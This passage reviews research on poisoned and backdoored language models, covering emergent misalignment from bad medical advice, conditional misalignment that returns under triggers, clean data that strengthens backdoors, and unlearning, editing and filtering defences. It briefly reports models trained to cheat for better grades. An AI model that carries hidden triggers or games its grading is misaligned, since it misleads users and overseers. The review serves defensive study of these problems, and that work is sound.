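Epifano (2026), an independent researcher, ran a closer test in *Correct, Don't Delete*. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 of Turner's bad medical answers and the same number of ordinary conversations. He then trained copies of the damaged model for another 107 steps, each on one of three sets of 1,712 examples. The first set contained corrected answers to a quarter of the poisoned questions, the second good answers to different medical questions, and the third ordinary chat.

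To measure general behaviour, Epifano collected 20 answers to each of 56 questions and had a language model judge score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A coherent answer with an alignment score below 30 counted as misaligned. He also asked 200 medical questions kept out of all the training data and had the judge compare each answer with a good one. The table gives averages over three training runs. Some of the medical scores are calculated from the differences he reports.

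| Further training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Quality of medical answers (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Good answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | about 73 |
| Corrected answers to poisoned questions | 2.4% | 75 |
| Original model, before the bad advice | 0.45% | 85.5 |

Retraining on good answers returned general behaviour almost to normal. It also improved the medical answers, but they stayed at least ten points worse than the original model's. The remaining gap could come from leftover bad advice or from so much fine-tuning on one style of answer.

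Retraining on good medical answers worked much better than retraining on ordinary chat, and the good answers didn't have to address the poisoned questions. This is consistent with the model having learned a general tendency to give bad advice rather than thousands of separate false claims. But even if its advice improved in general, the model may still repeat particular claims, such as that Orvantel, the fictional painkiller, is safe with alcohol. Both tests used questions that the model had not trained on, and 5,137 of the bad answers were never corrected. Asking the questions that those answers addressed would show whether the model still repeats the false claims.

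Epifano leaves open whether the repair removed the tendency or suppressed it. He also mentions a study by Rao and colleagues (2026) in which apparently quick repairs mostly disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. His own three retraining sets had answers of roughly equal length, so length can't easily explain why the medical sets did better than ordinary chat, but it could still explain part of the improvement from all three.

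He also tried fixing the data before training the model on it. Deleting half of the bad answers lowered the share of misaligned answers only from 28.5% to 26.3%, while replacing them with good ones lowered it to 14.1%. Part of the difference arose because a third of the training examples were still bad after the deletion, compared with a quarter after the replacement. But the good answers also taught the model something, since replacing a quarter of the bad answers raised medical quality by 17 points, while deleting them raised it by 4.5 points.

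Every version of the model scored within one point of the original on multiple-choice questions from MedQA and the medical parts of MMLU, even though the judged quality of the versions' written answers differed by more than 50 points.

### Misbehaviour that returns in the right context

A model retrained on good answers may still misbehave when a question resembles the bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When an added instruction asked for answers in a code-like format, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction. The original GPT-4o's rate was 0% with the same instruction.

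This is evidence against complete removal, but the remaining effect is tiny. If the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three models, 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400.

The effect was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the good and bad examples in one training set instead of adding the good ones afterwards. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o misbehaved in at most 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions, but in 22.3% when the format resembled code. GPT-4.1 misbehaved in 31.2% of its answers in the code-like format. The good conversations contained no code, so the mixture did not teach the models to behave well in that context.

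In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) found the same pattern with medical advice. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 bad medical answers and tried mixing in 1,080 good answers to general questions. They then tested the model on unrelated questions preceded by a sentence about a medical situation, and on 50 new medical questions. A language model judged the answers in much the same way as in Epifano's study.

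| Training data | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, general questions after a medical sentence | Misaligned, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical answers only | 34.4% | 75.3% | 98.3% |
| With general good answers | 5.6% | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| With general good answers, half of them in a medical context | 6.0% | 12.8% | 98.6% |
| 600 bad medical answers among 5,400 ordinary conversations | 1.7% | 22.0% | 95.5% |

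Mai and Kaczér explain this as a misleading correlation in the training data. Medical contexts appear only with bad answers, so the model learns to give bad answers whenever the context is medical. To break the link, they copied sentences that describe a situation from the training questions with bad answers and put them in front of ordinary questions, whose good answers they left unchanged. This removed most of the effect of the added medical sentence (third row of the table), although the program received no information about which subject was affected.

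The last column, which matters most for patients, shows that none of the mixtures stopped the model from giving bad medical advice. Mai and Kaczér intended this, because they wanted a defence to limit the side effects of fine-tuning without undoing the task the customer had chosen. Still, a developer who tested the model in the last row with only general questions would have found a rate of 1.7%, even though about 95% of its answers to medical questions were bad.

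Many of the answers counted as conditional misalignment may also be ordinary bad medical advice. With the best mixture, when the prompt included a medical sentence, 90% of the remaining misaligned answers responded to that sentence rather than to the question. For example, if a user mentioned a stomach ache in passing, the model gave bad advice about the stomach ache.

These results don't contradict Epifano's. Mai and Kaczér mixed good answers on other subjects into the bad training, while Epifano used good medical answers and added them afterwards. But he did not put medical sentences in front of his general questions, and he acknowledges that his repaired models might fail such a test.

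### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

Besides hiding a problem, mixing in clean data can help cause one. In experiments reported in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), poisoned examples alone failed to install a backdoor, but adding clean examples made it work.

One experiment relied on language models' ability to pick up a habit from another copy's output even when the output doesn't show it. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. A fresh copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After this training, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question contained the name, and never when it didn't. Training for as many steps on the original 5,000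 lists alone had no effect.

In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating to get a better grade for its work, after an instruction that more or less asked it to. The clean examples paired an ordinary instruction with ordinary answers to similar tasks. When all 970 training examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned under the cheating instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. Under the ordinary instruction, the rate stayed at about 4.5%. These figures come from the point in each training run where misalignment under the cheating instruction was highest, so the rates for a finished model are probably lower.

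Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple statistical model. Every poisoned example contains both a task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger. The model can't tell which of them goes with the bad behaviour, and it tends to settle on the task because the task makes up much more of the example. Clean examples of the same task show that the task is harmless, which leaves the trigger. In their formula, the share of the bad behaviour that appears when a new question contains the trigger is

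L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is then about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding any number of unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

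The kind of clean data also affected the results. In the cheating experiment, replacing the matching examples with general instructions reduced the misalignment rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems reduced it to 6.0%. The formula doesn't explain every result, since another model, Gemma 3, learned to answer in German when trained on enough poisoned lists, without any clean data. Clarke and colleagues treat their account as a simplified hypothesis.

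The finding applies to data mixed together before fine-tuning. It doesn't show that good examples added afterwards strengthen a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues did not test pre-training. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in both pre-training and fine-tuning, and found that the amount of clean data mixed in made little difference at either stage.

The effect also requires a trigger. When the researchers removed the names from the number lists, the model never answered in German. A plain false fact has no trigger in the usual sense, but a drug's name might act as one. If a fine-tuning set contains bad answers about Orvantel and good answers about every other painkiller, the good answers might teach the model to limit its bad advice to Orvantel. Clarke and colleagues didn't test this, but by their reasoning the remedy would be good answers about Orvantel itself.

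### Harmful answers about real patient notes

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, used more realistic medical tasks. For each patient, a model read a summary of a hospital discharge note and had to say whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drug to prescribe and which tests to order. The researchers used summaries of 1,200 notes, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing, and fine-tuned eight models on either normal or harmful answers. The table shows three of these models.

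| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | After normal answers | After harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recommends the vaccine | 88.1% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o, dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, recommends the vaccine | 99.5% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, dangerous drug combination | 3.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, recommends the vaccine | 8.0% | 86.6% | 2.5% |
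| Llama 2 70B, dangerous drug combination | 1.5% | 1.0% | 80.6% |

The damage grew with the share of harmful examples, as it did in Wang and colleagues' mixtures. Yang and colleagues conclude that attacks on complex medical tasks need a lot of poisoned data, unlike the simple backdoors in other studies.

They also report that the poisoned GPT-4o models did about as well on medical exams as models trained on normal answers. This is true of most of the nine comparisons, but two show a drop that chance doesn't easily explain. The model trained to discourage vaccination scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, compared with 73.6% for the model trained on normal answers, and the one trained to prescribe dangerous drugs scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, compared with 67.7%. A hospital that received only the poisoned model probably wouldn't notice the drop, because it would have no matching clean model to compare it with.

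Yang and colleagues tested two defences for poisoned models, but did not try retraining them on good answers. The first defence shrank the largest changes that fine-tuning had made to Llama 3.3's weights. This reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 72% for unnecessary X-rays, but worked less well on tasks where the attack was more effective. The second reworded each question before it reached the model, which lowered the average success rate by 43 percentage points for the fine-tuned GPT-4o and 17 for Llama 3.3. Like any change to the prompt, rewording can only suppress the behaviour. Most of the benefit disappeared when the models' harmful training examples already included reworded questions.

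Fine-tuning on normal answers gives some indirect evidence about retraining. An unpoisoned Llama 2 70B at first recommended the vaccine for only 8% of patients. After fine-tuning on normal answers for 1,000 patients, it did so for 87%. A modest number of good examples can therefore reverse a habit from a model's original training, at least when the examples address the same question as the test. But the model's reluctance may have been excessive caution rather than a false belief about vaccines, and nobody tested whether the reluctance returned when the question changed.

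### Why late learning may be easier to undo

Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to strengthen a pattern that the model already contains. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it more active, and when the researchers weakened it, the models gave fewer misaligned answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report similar patterns in four open models and could return misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour by adjusting a single pattern. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies such a pattern before any bad fine-tuning.

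If this is right, a repair only has to weaken one tendency. Good examples on almost any subject help because they all push the model in the same direction. The model also still has the correct medical knowledge it had before the bad training. This is especially clear in Epifano's experiment, where fine-tuning changed only a small add-on to one layer and left the original weights unchanged, so removing the add-on would have restored the original model exactly.

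A false claim repeated throughout pre-training differs in both respects. The model may never have learned the correct version, so it would have to learn it during the repair. Training on good answers about other medicines may also not remove the claim, as with Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals. A tendency learned late from a few thousand examples may therefore be much easier to reverse than a false claim learned early from many.

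This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. Deeb and Roger found that facts a model had learned in fine-tuning were easier to unlearn than facts from pre-training. By contrast, the false facts that Slocum and colleagues planted after pre-training held up well against argument. However, their models had trained on 40,000 documents for each fact, and the researchers challenged the models with prompts rather than retraining them on corrections. The studies differ in when the model learned the bad material, how much of it there was, and whether it taught a fact or a tendency, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

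A direct test would vary only when a model sees the false information. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same false passages about a drug, spreading them throughout pre-training for one copy and placing them at the end for the other. They would then retrain both copies on the same good medical answers, some of which mention the drug, and compare them with a model that never saw the false passages. Repeating the experiment without the answers about the drug would show whether good advice on other subjects can correct a specific false claim.

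## Unlearning when some of the poisoned documents are known

Retraining on good answers doesn't require knowing which documents contained the bad advice. A developer who has found some of them can also try unlearning, which is meant to reverse what the model learned from those documents. The goal is a model like one trained without them, for a small fraction of the computation. In experiments so far, unlearning has often weakened the effect of poisoned data but has not reliably removed it. Many of these experiments used image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to a false medical claim in a language model.

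### What unlearning should produce

Let D be the full training set, P the poisoned documents in it, and R all the other documents. The developer has a model trained on D and wants one that behaves as if she had trained it on R alone.

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so the target is a range of possible models rather than a single one. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, a comparison of 23 unlearning methods on image classifiers, set out the usual definition. Unlearning is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training on R would. It is approximate if, for any set S of possible models,

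Pr(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(model trained on R is in S) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, any outcome would be at most about 10.5% more likely after unlearning than after clean training. Checking this directly would take a very large number of training runs, so researchers test the model's behaviour instead.

This goal differs from Deeb and Roger's, which requires the final weights to contain no information about a fact. A model trained on R still learns whatever R contains. If R includes the official warning about drinking alcohol with Orvantel, the fictional painkiller, the repaired model should give that warning, and a model that knew nothing about the drug would fail. But if R also includes unnoticed copies of the false claim, a perfectly unlearned model might still repeat it.

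### Ascent, combined training and damping

Gradient ascent runs the training procedure backwards on the poisoned documents. It adjusts the weights to raise the loss, which training normally lowers:

L_P = average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over P

This loss has no upper limit, because −log p keeps growing as p approaches zero. The procedure therefore has no natural stopping point, and it can ruin abilities unrelated to the poison.

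Ascent also doesn't determine what replaces the unwanted answer. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, show why this matters. A model gives every possible output k a score, z_k, and converts the scores into probabilities, p_k. If ascent could adjust the scores directly, a step of size η against an unwanted output y would change them by

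Δz_y = −η(1 − p_y), and Δz_k = ηp_k for every other output

When a training step makes one word less likely, the most likely alternative gains the most. Suppose a model continues "Drinking wine with Orvantel is" with "safe" at a probability of 0.70, "harmless" at 0.20 and "dangerous" at 0.01. A step against "safe" raises the score of "harmless" twenty times as much as that of "dangerous", so the model could end up making the same false claim in other words. In a backdoored classifier, the trigger may start to produce a different wrong label, which Chapagain and colleagues call trigger shifting.

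A common remedy is to combine ascent with ordinary training on the retained documents, by minimising

L = L_R − L_P

where L_R is the average loss on R. The first term protects the model's other abilities and can teach it the right answer, but only if R contains that answer. The two terms also pull against each other, and the result depends on their balance. Negative preference optimisation, a related method, treats the poisoned outputs as the rejected answers in preference training, which makes a collapse less likely.

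Damping involves no further training. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) estimates how important each weight is to the poisoned examples and to the training set as a whole, using the average squared derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Call these two values I_P and I_D. Wherever I_P > αI_D, SSD multiplies the weight by

β = min(λI_D / I_P, 1)

With α = 10 and λ = 1, for example, a weight 20 times as important to the poison as to the training set would shrink to a twentieth of its value. SSD usually fails by damaging the rest of the model. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) suspect in *Potion* that this happens mainly when SSD wrongly estimates I_D as close to zero. The weight then appears far more important to the poison than to the training set, so SSD shrinks it even though the model needs it.

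### Eight methods, given all the poison

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods, including ascent, combined training and SSD. Other methods continued training on clean data or changed only the last few layers. Each method received every poisoned example and could use up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. This allowance is generous, since for Olmo 3 it would cover 593 billion tokens of pre-training, about thirteen times the whole of its post-training.

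Their language model was GPT-2 with 355 million weights. They fine-tuned it for ten passes through 25,000 film reviews to classify each as positive or negative, then allowed one pass for unlearning. In the main tests they poisoned 1.5% of the reviews, or 375. One kind of poison installed a backdoor, which made the model output the label the attacker had chosen when the trigger was present.

The other kind added random noise to the inputs of a GPT-2 classifier. The noise hardly affects what a model does, but it leaves a trace that researchers can measure. For each noisy example, they computed

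I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

where ξ is the noise, ε is here its standard deviation, and g shows how the loss changes with small changes to the clean input. If a model has never seen the noise, the values of I average about zero. A higher average shows that the noise still influences the weights.

None of the six methods Pawelczyk and colleagues tried against GPT-2's backdoor removed it. None of the seven they tried against the noise fully erased its trace, but three reduced it: retraining the last layers from scratch, continuing ordinary training with random changes to each update, and, to some extent, SCRUB, which trains a copy to imitate the original selectively. The first two failed against the backdoor. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that resetting the last layers badly damages a model's ability to generate text. The random changes lowered the language model's accuracy by 10%. Gradient ascent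 reduced the effects of both kinds of poison in an image classifier but didn't do the same in GPT-2.

A standard test for leftover training data would have missed many of these failures. In this test, low loss on an example suggests that the model trained on it. Most of the methods did well on the test, but the noise measure showed that the deleted examples still affected the model. This is evidence that the methods did not fully remove the examples' influence, but it doesn't show that users would get worse answers, because the noise was harmless.

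The degree of failure varied widely. In one test, the researchers poisoned 1,250 of 50,000 pictures to lower an image classifier's accuracy on everything. The table shows its accuracy after ten passes of each treatment.

| Treatment of the image classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Continued training on clean pictures | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| Continued training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
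| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, alone or combined with ordinary training | 10.0% |
| Retraining the whole model without the poison | 89.2% |

Continued training recovered 87% of the lost accuracy, a useful repair that falls short of removal. Ascent left the model no better than chance at choosing among ten categories. Continued training typically failed against poison aimed at particular inputs, so success against one kind of poison is weak evidence of success against another. *MUBox* also reports that the results of unlearning poison varied a lot with the type of attack. An earlier paper, *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), found that no method it tried fully undid the effect of deliberately wrong labels, although some reduced it.

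The language experiment was easy in some respects, because the researchers knew every poisoned review and the poison arrived in fine-tuning, when it may be easier to undo. But a backdoor is hard to remove because clean reviews don't contradict it. Continued training might work better against a false claim about a well-known drug, since the retained text contains the truth. The researchers also tested only one small model on one simple task.

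### Why clean training may miss the poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. The first is that poisoned examples may move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so reversing the change takes more steps than the unlearning methods are allowed. They tested this by fitting a simple classifier to features from an image model. Removing poisoned examples changed the classifier's ideal weights much more than removing random clean ones.

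The direction of the change may matter as well. In a linear regression, they found that the updates from clean examples were almost at right angles to the change needed to undo the poison. A developer could then train on clean data for a long time and remove hardly any of the poison's effect. This would fit Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, in which only training on the true capitals suppressed the false ones.

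These explanations come from models far simpler than a language model, and they can't be complete. If direction were the only problem, gradient ascent should have worked on GPT-2, because it uses the poisoned examples themselves.

### Teaching a model to ignore the trigger

Chapagain and colleagues tried to avoid trigger shifting by training a model to respond in the same way with and without the trigger. For each clean text they made a copy containing the suspected trigger, then minimised

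L = L_clean + L_pred + 0.1 L_rep + 0.05 L_reg

L_clean is the ordinary loss on clean text. L_pred measures how much the two versions' output probabilities differ, and L_rep measures how much their hidden states differ. L_reg penalises large changes from the weights' starting values.

They tested the new method on five models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2 with about 7 billion weights. Each model had learned to sort text into two or four categories and contained one of three backdoors. The main measure was the gap in accuracy, on text containing the trigger, between the treated model and a model retrained on clean data. The new method left a smaller gap than the strongest older method in 30 of 45 settings. In one of those 30, the gap was 0.36 percentage points, compared with 12.10 for the older method.

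Measured by the share of texts that still received the attacker's chosen label, the new method did better in only 17 of the 45 settings. When Mistral classified news articles and the trigger was based on sentence structure, accuracy stayed 31.7 points below the retrained model's. The method also relies on another program to find suspicious examples and work out the trigger, and the researchers didn't test how errors at that stage affect the result. They say their mathematical argument doesn't guarantee deletion.

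The repair also took more training than the poisoning, with ten passes through the data compared with five for the original poisoned fine-tuning. A developer who still had the original model and clean data could have started again in fewer passes, so the method makes most sense for someone who received only the poisoned model.

The repair also has no obvious equivalent for a plain false fact. A backdoored model gives the right response when the trigger is absent, so the repair can copy that response. A model that has learned that Orvantel is safe with alcohol gives the wrong answer even without a trigger, so there is no correct response to copy.

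### When part of the poison is still hidden

Developers will rarely find every poisoned document. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), by Goel and colleagues, focuses on this problem. If a developer has found only K, a part of the poisoned set P, then deleting K and retraining from scratch still trains the new model on the rest of P. Retraining can therefore fail, even though it is the standard that other methods try to match when all of P is known.

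Goel's group tested this on image classifiers poisoned to assign any picture containing a small patch to one category. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) recounts that retraining without a random half of the poisoned pictures did not eliminate the backdoor, but retraining without any of them did. Schoepf and colleagues report that other leading methods had limited success, and only when the developer had found at least 80% of the poison.

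This could be very difficult with language models, since 250 documents were enough to install Souly and colleagues' simple backdoor. If an attacker planted 1,000 such documents, a developer would have to find more than 750 before retraining could be expected to help, or more than 9,750 if the attacker planted 10,000. Partial deletion may work better against a false fact. If the effect depends on the balance between true and false text, deleting half of the false articles should weaken the claim even when it doesn't eliminate it.

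SSD did better than retraining in Goel's tests because it doesn't train on the contaminated data again. It uses the known poisoned pictures to find the weights that respond to the patch, then shrinks those weights, which also weakens the effect of the poisoned pictures nobody has found. But SSD reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by 5.68% on average and sometimes by as much as 20%.

Schoepf and colleagues changed how SSD estimates importance, to avoid the extreme ratios that damage a model. They also found a way to choose the damping strength without knowing how much poison remains. Their search uses the model's falling accuracy on the known poison as a stand-in for its accuracy on the unknown poison, then allows for some extra forgetting. They poisoned between 0.2% and 2% of the pictures in two collections and varied how many of the poisoned pictures the developer had found, from one to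 all.

| Method, image classifiers | Poison healed | Loss of general accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.68% | – |
| SSD | 83.41% | 5.68% |
| Schoepf and colleagues' version | 93.72% | 1.41% |

A picture with the patch counted as "healed" only if the model put it in its true category; avoiding the attacker's category was not enough. The figures combine cases where the developer had found almost none of the poisoned data with cases where she had found nearly all of it, so retraining presumably did much better than 40.68% when she had found nearly all of it.

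Every poisoned picture in the main test contained the same patch, which is why a few could represent the rest. False medical articles may have less in common. A model might use many of the same weights for what it learned from different articles claiming that Orvantel is safe with alcohol, so finding some of those articles could help with the rest. Finding them would probably help little with a separate set of false articles on insulin. Nobody has tested this kind of damping on false medical articles.

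### Tracing poison from one wrong answer

A developer may know that a model is giving a wrong answer without having found a single poisoned document. Li and colleagues designed Δ-Influence for this situation. It builds on influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. In one form, with the sign chosen so that a high score means the example supported the output, the score is

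influence = ∇L(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(training example)

Each ∇L is a list showing how the loss on that item changes with each weight. H is a matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which allows for how strongly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place. Ranking training examples by this score alone found few of the poisoned pictures in Li and colleagues' tests and wrongly flagged many clean ones. Δ-Influence instead looks for scores that collapse when the output changes:

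1. Take one picture that the model puts in the wrong category, and score every training picture's influence on that result.
2. Pair the picture with a random different label, and blur, rotate or recolour it.
3. Calculate all the scores again and record how far each one falls.
4. Repeat this with several different alterations.
5. Flag the training pictures whose scores drop sharply almost every time, then unlearn them or retrain without them.

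Poisoned pictures support one specific error, so their influence drops once the label changes, while clean pictures show no such consistent pattern. Li and colleagues report that using this difference led to the best unlearning across three kinds of attack and several sets of pictures. SSD and SCRUB worked well when the flagged set was reasonably accurate but lost a lot of accuracy when it contained many clean pictures. Retraining without the flagged set and continuing training on the remaining pictures were both much less affected by clean pictures flagged by mistake.

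False alarms would be a bigger problem with web text than in the image experiments. One of those experiments had 125 poisoned pictures among 50,000. A program that found all 125 but also flagged 1% of the clean pictures would flag about 500 clean ones, four for every poisoned one. At the lowest poison rate, the larger New York University model trained on the equivalent of roughly 1,750 false articles. If its other documents were about as long, there were some 175 million of them. Flagging one in 10,000 of those would produce about 17,500 false alarms, ten for every poisoned article.

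For a known false claim, searching the training text would be simpler than using influence scores. The developer could look for documents that mention both Orvantel and alcohol, and have somebody read them. Influence scores might be more useful when a model gives bad advice on many subjects and no words identify the source. Using them still requires at least one observed error, so they can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

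### Relearning and distillation

Even when a model passes all of these tests, the false knowledge may be easy to bring back, as most forgotten facts were in Deeb and Roger's relearning test. Their test would need some changes to work for poisoned data, because they made unpoisoned models forget true facts, whereas the aim here is to remove false facts and restore the true ones.

In a suitable test, researchers would plant several hundred independent false claims in a model, unlearn all of them, retrain the model on half and check whether the other half returned. The clean control would need the same retraining, because a model trained on hundreds of false medical claims may start giving bad medical advice in general, as the fine-tuning experiments showed, and some of its new errors would match planted claims by chance. The test would show that unlearning had left the old claims in the weights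 only if the claims left out of retraining appeared sooner or in greater numbers than in the control.

Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, can remove knowledge that unlearning only hides. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a fresh network trained to imitate an unlearned model did not inherit its hidden knowledge. Training a fresh network takes a lot of computing, so they also tried adding random noise to the weights of a copy of the unlearned model, then training the copy to imitate the unlearned model. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the retraining longer. At its strongest setting, this method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing.

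That is a saving, but distillation still takes six to eight times the 10% allowance in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests. The new model also learns from the first model's outputs, so if those still include the claim that Orvantel is safe with alcohol, it will learn that too. Distillation can come close to removing knowledge that unlearning has thoroughly suppressed, but it can't correct an answer that unlearning failed to change.

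### Editing a single fact

A developer who knows which claim is false could also edit the model's weights directly to change it, without finding the documents the model learned it from. Unlike the activation patching described earlier, this edit is permanent and doesn't require a clean model.

One approach treats a layer inside the model as a store of associations. The layer multiplies an incoming pattern k, which might represent "Orvantel", by a matrix of weights W, and the result, Wk, carries what the model associates with the drug. To replace this with a new result v, the simplest edit is

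W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new matrix gives W′k = v. The output for a pattern x at right angles to k does not change, because kᵀx = 0. Outputs for patterns similar to k change in proportion to that similarity, so the edit is more local when the model represents different subjects more distinctly.

The clearest medical evidence comes from *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024), which used a method of this kind to replace correct biomedical associations with false ones, rather than the reverse. The study tested 1,025 facts, and each edit changed a single layer, about 1.1% of the model's weights. On average, the probability of the correct completion fell and that of the false one rose, with both the original wording and a paraphrase. The model's perplexity, a general measure of how well it predicts text, did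 not change.

The edits also affected longer answers. After one edit, a model that was asked about nitroprusside in several ways described the drug, which lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. Across all the facts, freely written answers became more similar to the false statements, as measured by a language model trained on biomedical text. This measure is weak because a statement and its denial can also score as similar, as they did in the knowledge-graph checker.

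Other results suggest that an edit can affect more or less than intended. When Han and colleagues inserted the claim that aspirin treats cancer, the model also wrote more often about genes, cells and chemotherapy. When they edited Llama 3 with 1,048 false statements linked to medical exam questions, the model changed its answer on only 36.0% of the questions. A successful edit may therefore have no effect when the model has to use the fact to solve a problem.

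The mathematics works equally well for a true fact, so a developer could probably restore the warning about Orvantel in a way that survives rewording. This might even be easier than inserting a falsehood if the training data also contained accurate text about the drug. It is much more doubtful that the correction would hold when the model reasons. Slocum and colleagues tried direct editing alongside their synthetic documents, but it failed to implant facts deeply. Poisoned articles also contain supporting details, such as an invented trial in which patients drank wine without harm. An edit that changes the answer to "Is Orvantel safe with alcohol?" leaves that trial in the weights, and a model asked to write a discharge leaflet might reason from it back to the false claim. None of these experiments tested such a task on a model that had learned a falsehood in pre-training and then been corrected.

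## Filtering the data before training

Repairing finished models has had mixed results, so cleaner training data looks like the obvious alternative. People use that phrase for four different measures. Filtering before training and retraining from scratch are meant to produce a model that was never trained on the false claim and so has nothing to suppress or unlearn. Continued training on trusted text and extra weight for trusted sources are meant only to outweigh the claim.

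### Four meanings of cleaner data

| Measure | Extra cost | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering before pre-training | About 1% of the training computation, plus any good text lost | A way to recognise bad text before she knows which claims are false |
| Retraining from scratch after a discovery | A whole new training run | The original text and a way to find the poison in it |
| Continued training on trusted text | A few per cent of the original training | Reliable text that contradicts the claim |
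| More weight for trusted sources | Almost none | Sources that are reliable as a whole and cover the subject |

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to remove dangerous biology from training data. They estimated that filtering required 0.83% of the computation of a training run. However, it took 80 processors a day and a half, or roughly a fifth of the processor time used for training.

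Retraining is expensive even for small models. One run for a model with 6.9 billion weights took about five days on 128 processors, and all the group's pre-training runs together cost $476,000. The developer must then repeat the post-training. But she knows what to look for, and searching the text for documents that mention both alcohol and Orvantel, the fictional painkiller, is much easier than searching for every false claim somebody might have planted.

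Continued training starts from a model that has already learned the claim, so it may only suppress the claim rather than remove it. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an early study of offensive language, further training on cleaner text made models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but some prompts still led them to write it. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data weakened a backdoor trigger's effect only slowly.

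Giving a source more weight means sampling from it more often than its size warrants. In their mid-training, O'Brien and colleagues drew only half of the 50 billion tokens from the web, 23% from academic papers and 7% from Wikipedia. The false text stays in the collection but makes up a smaller share of what the model trains on. If the collection has ten reliable documents on Orvantel and 30 false web pages, training on each reliable document ten times changes the ratio from 10:30 to 100:30. This does much less against a backdoor, because reliable documents don't contradict the trigger. A developer might give less weight to the sources that the New York University group listed as lacking peer review or similar checks.

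### A filter for dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to release a model's weights publicly without giving users knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter worked in three steps:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted subjects, and the researchers kept the 6,178 most distinctive.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training set.
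3. The strict version discarded all the others. A gentler version passed them to a small classifier, which discarded a document if it gave any part of it more than about a 1% probability of being dangerous.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering, and did no instruction tuning. They tested the models on questions with four possible answers. One test showed the model all four answers, and the other compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer without showing it the list. Chance accuracy is about 25% on both tests.

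| Filter in both training stages | Dangerous biology, options shown | Dangerous biology, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models scored at chance when the answer options were hidden, but about ten points above chance when the options were shown, although O'Brien and colleagues had already removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They suspect that the models use general tricks for multiple-choice questions. The filter did little or no harm to the models' general ability.

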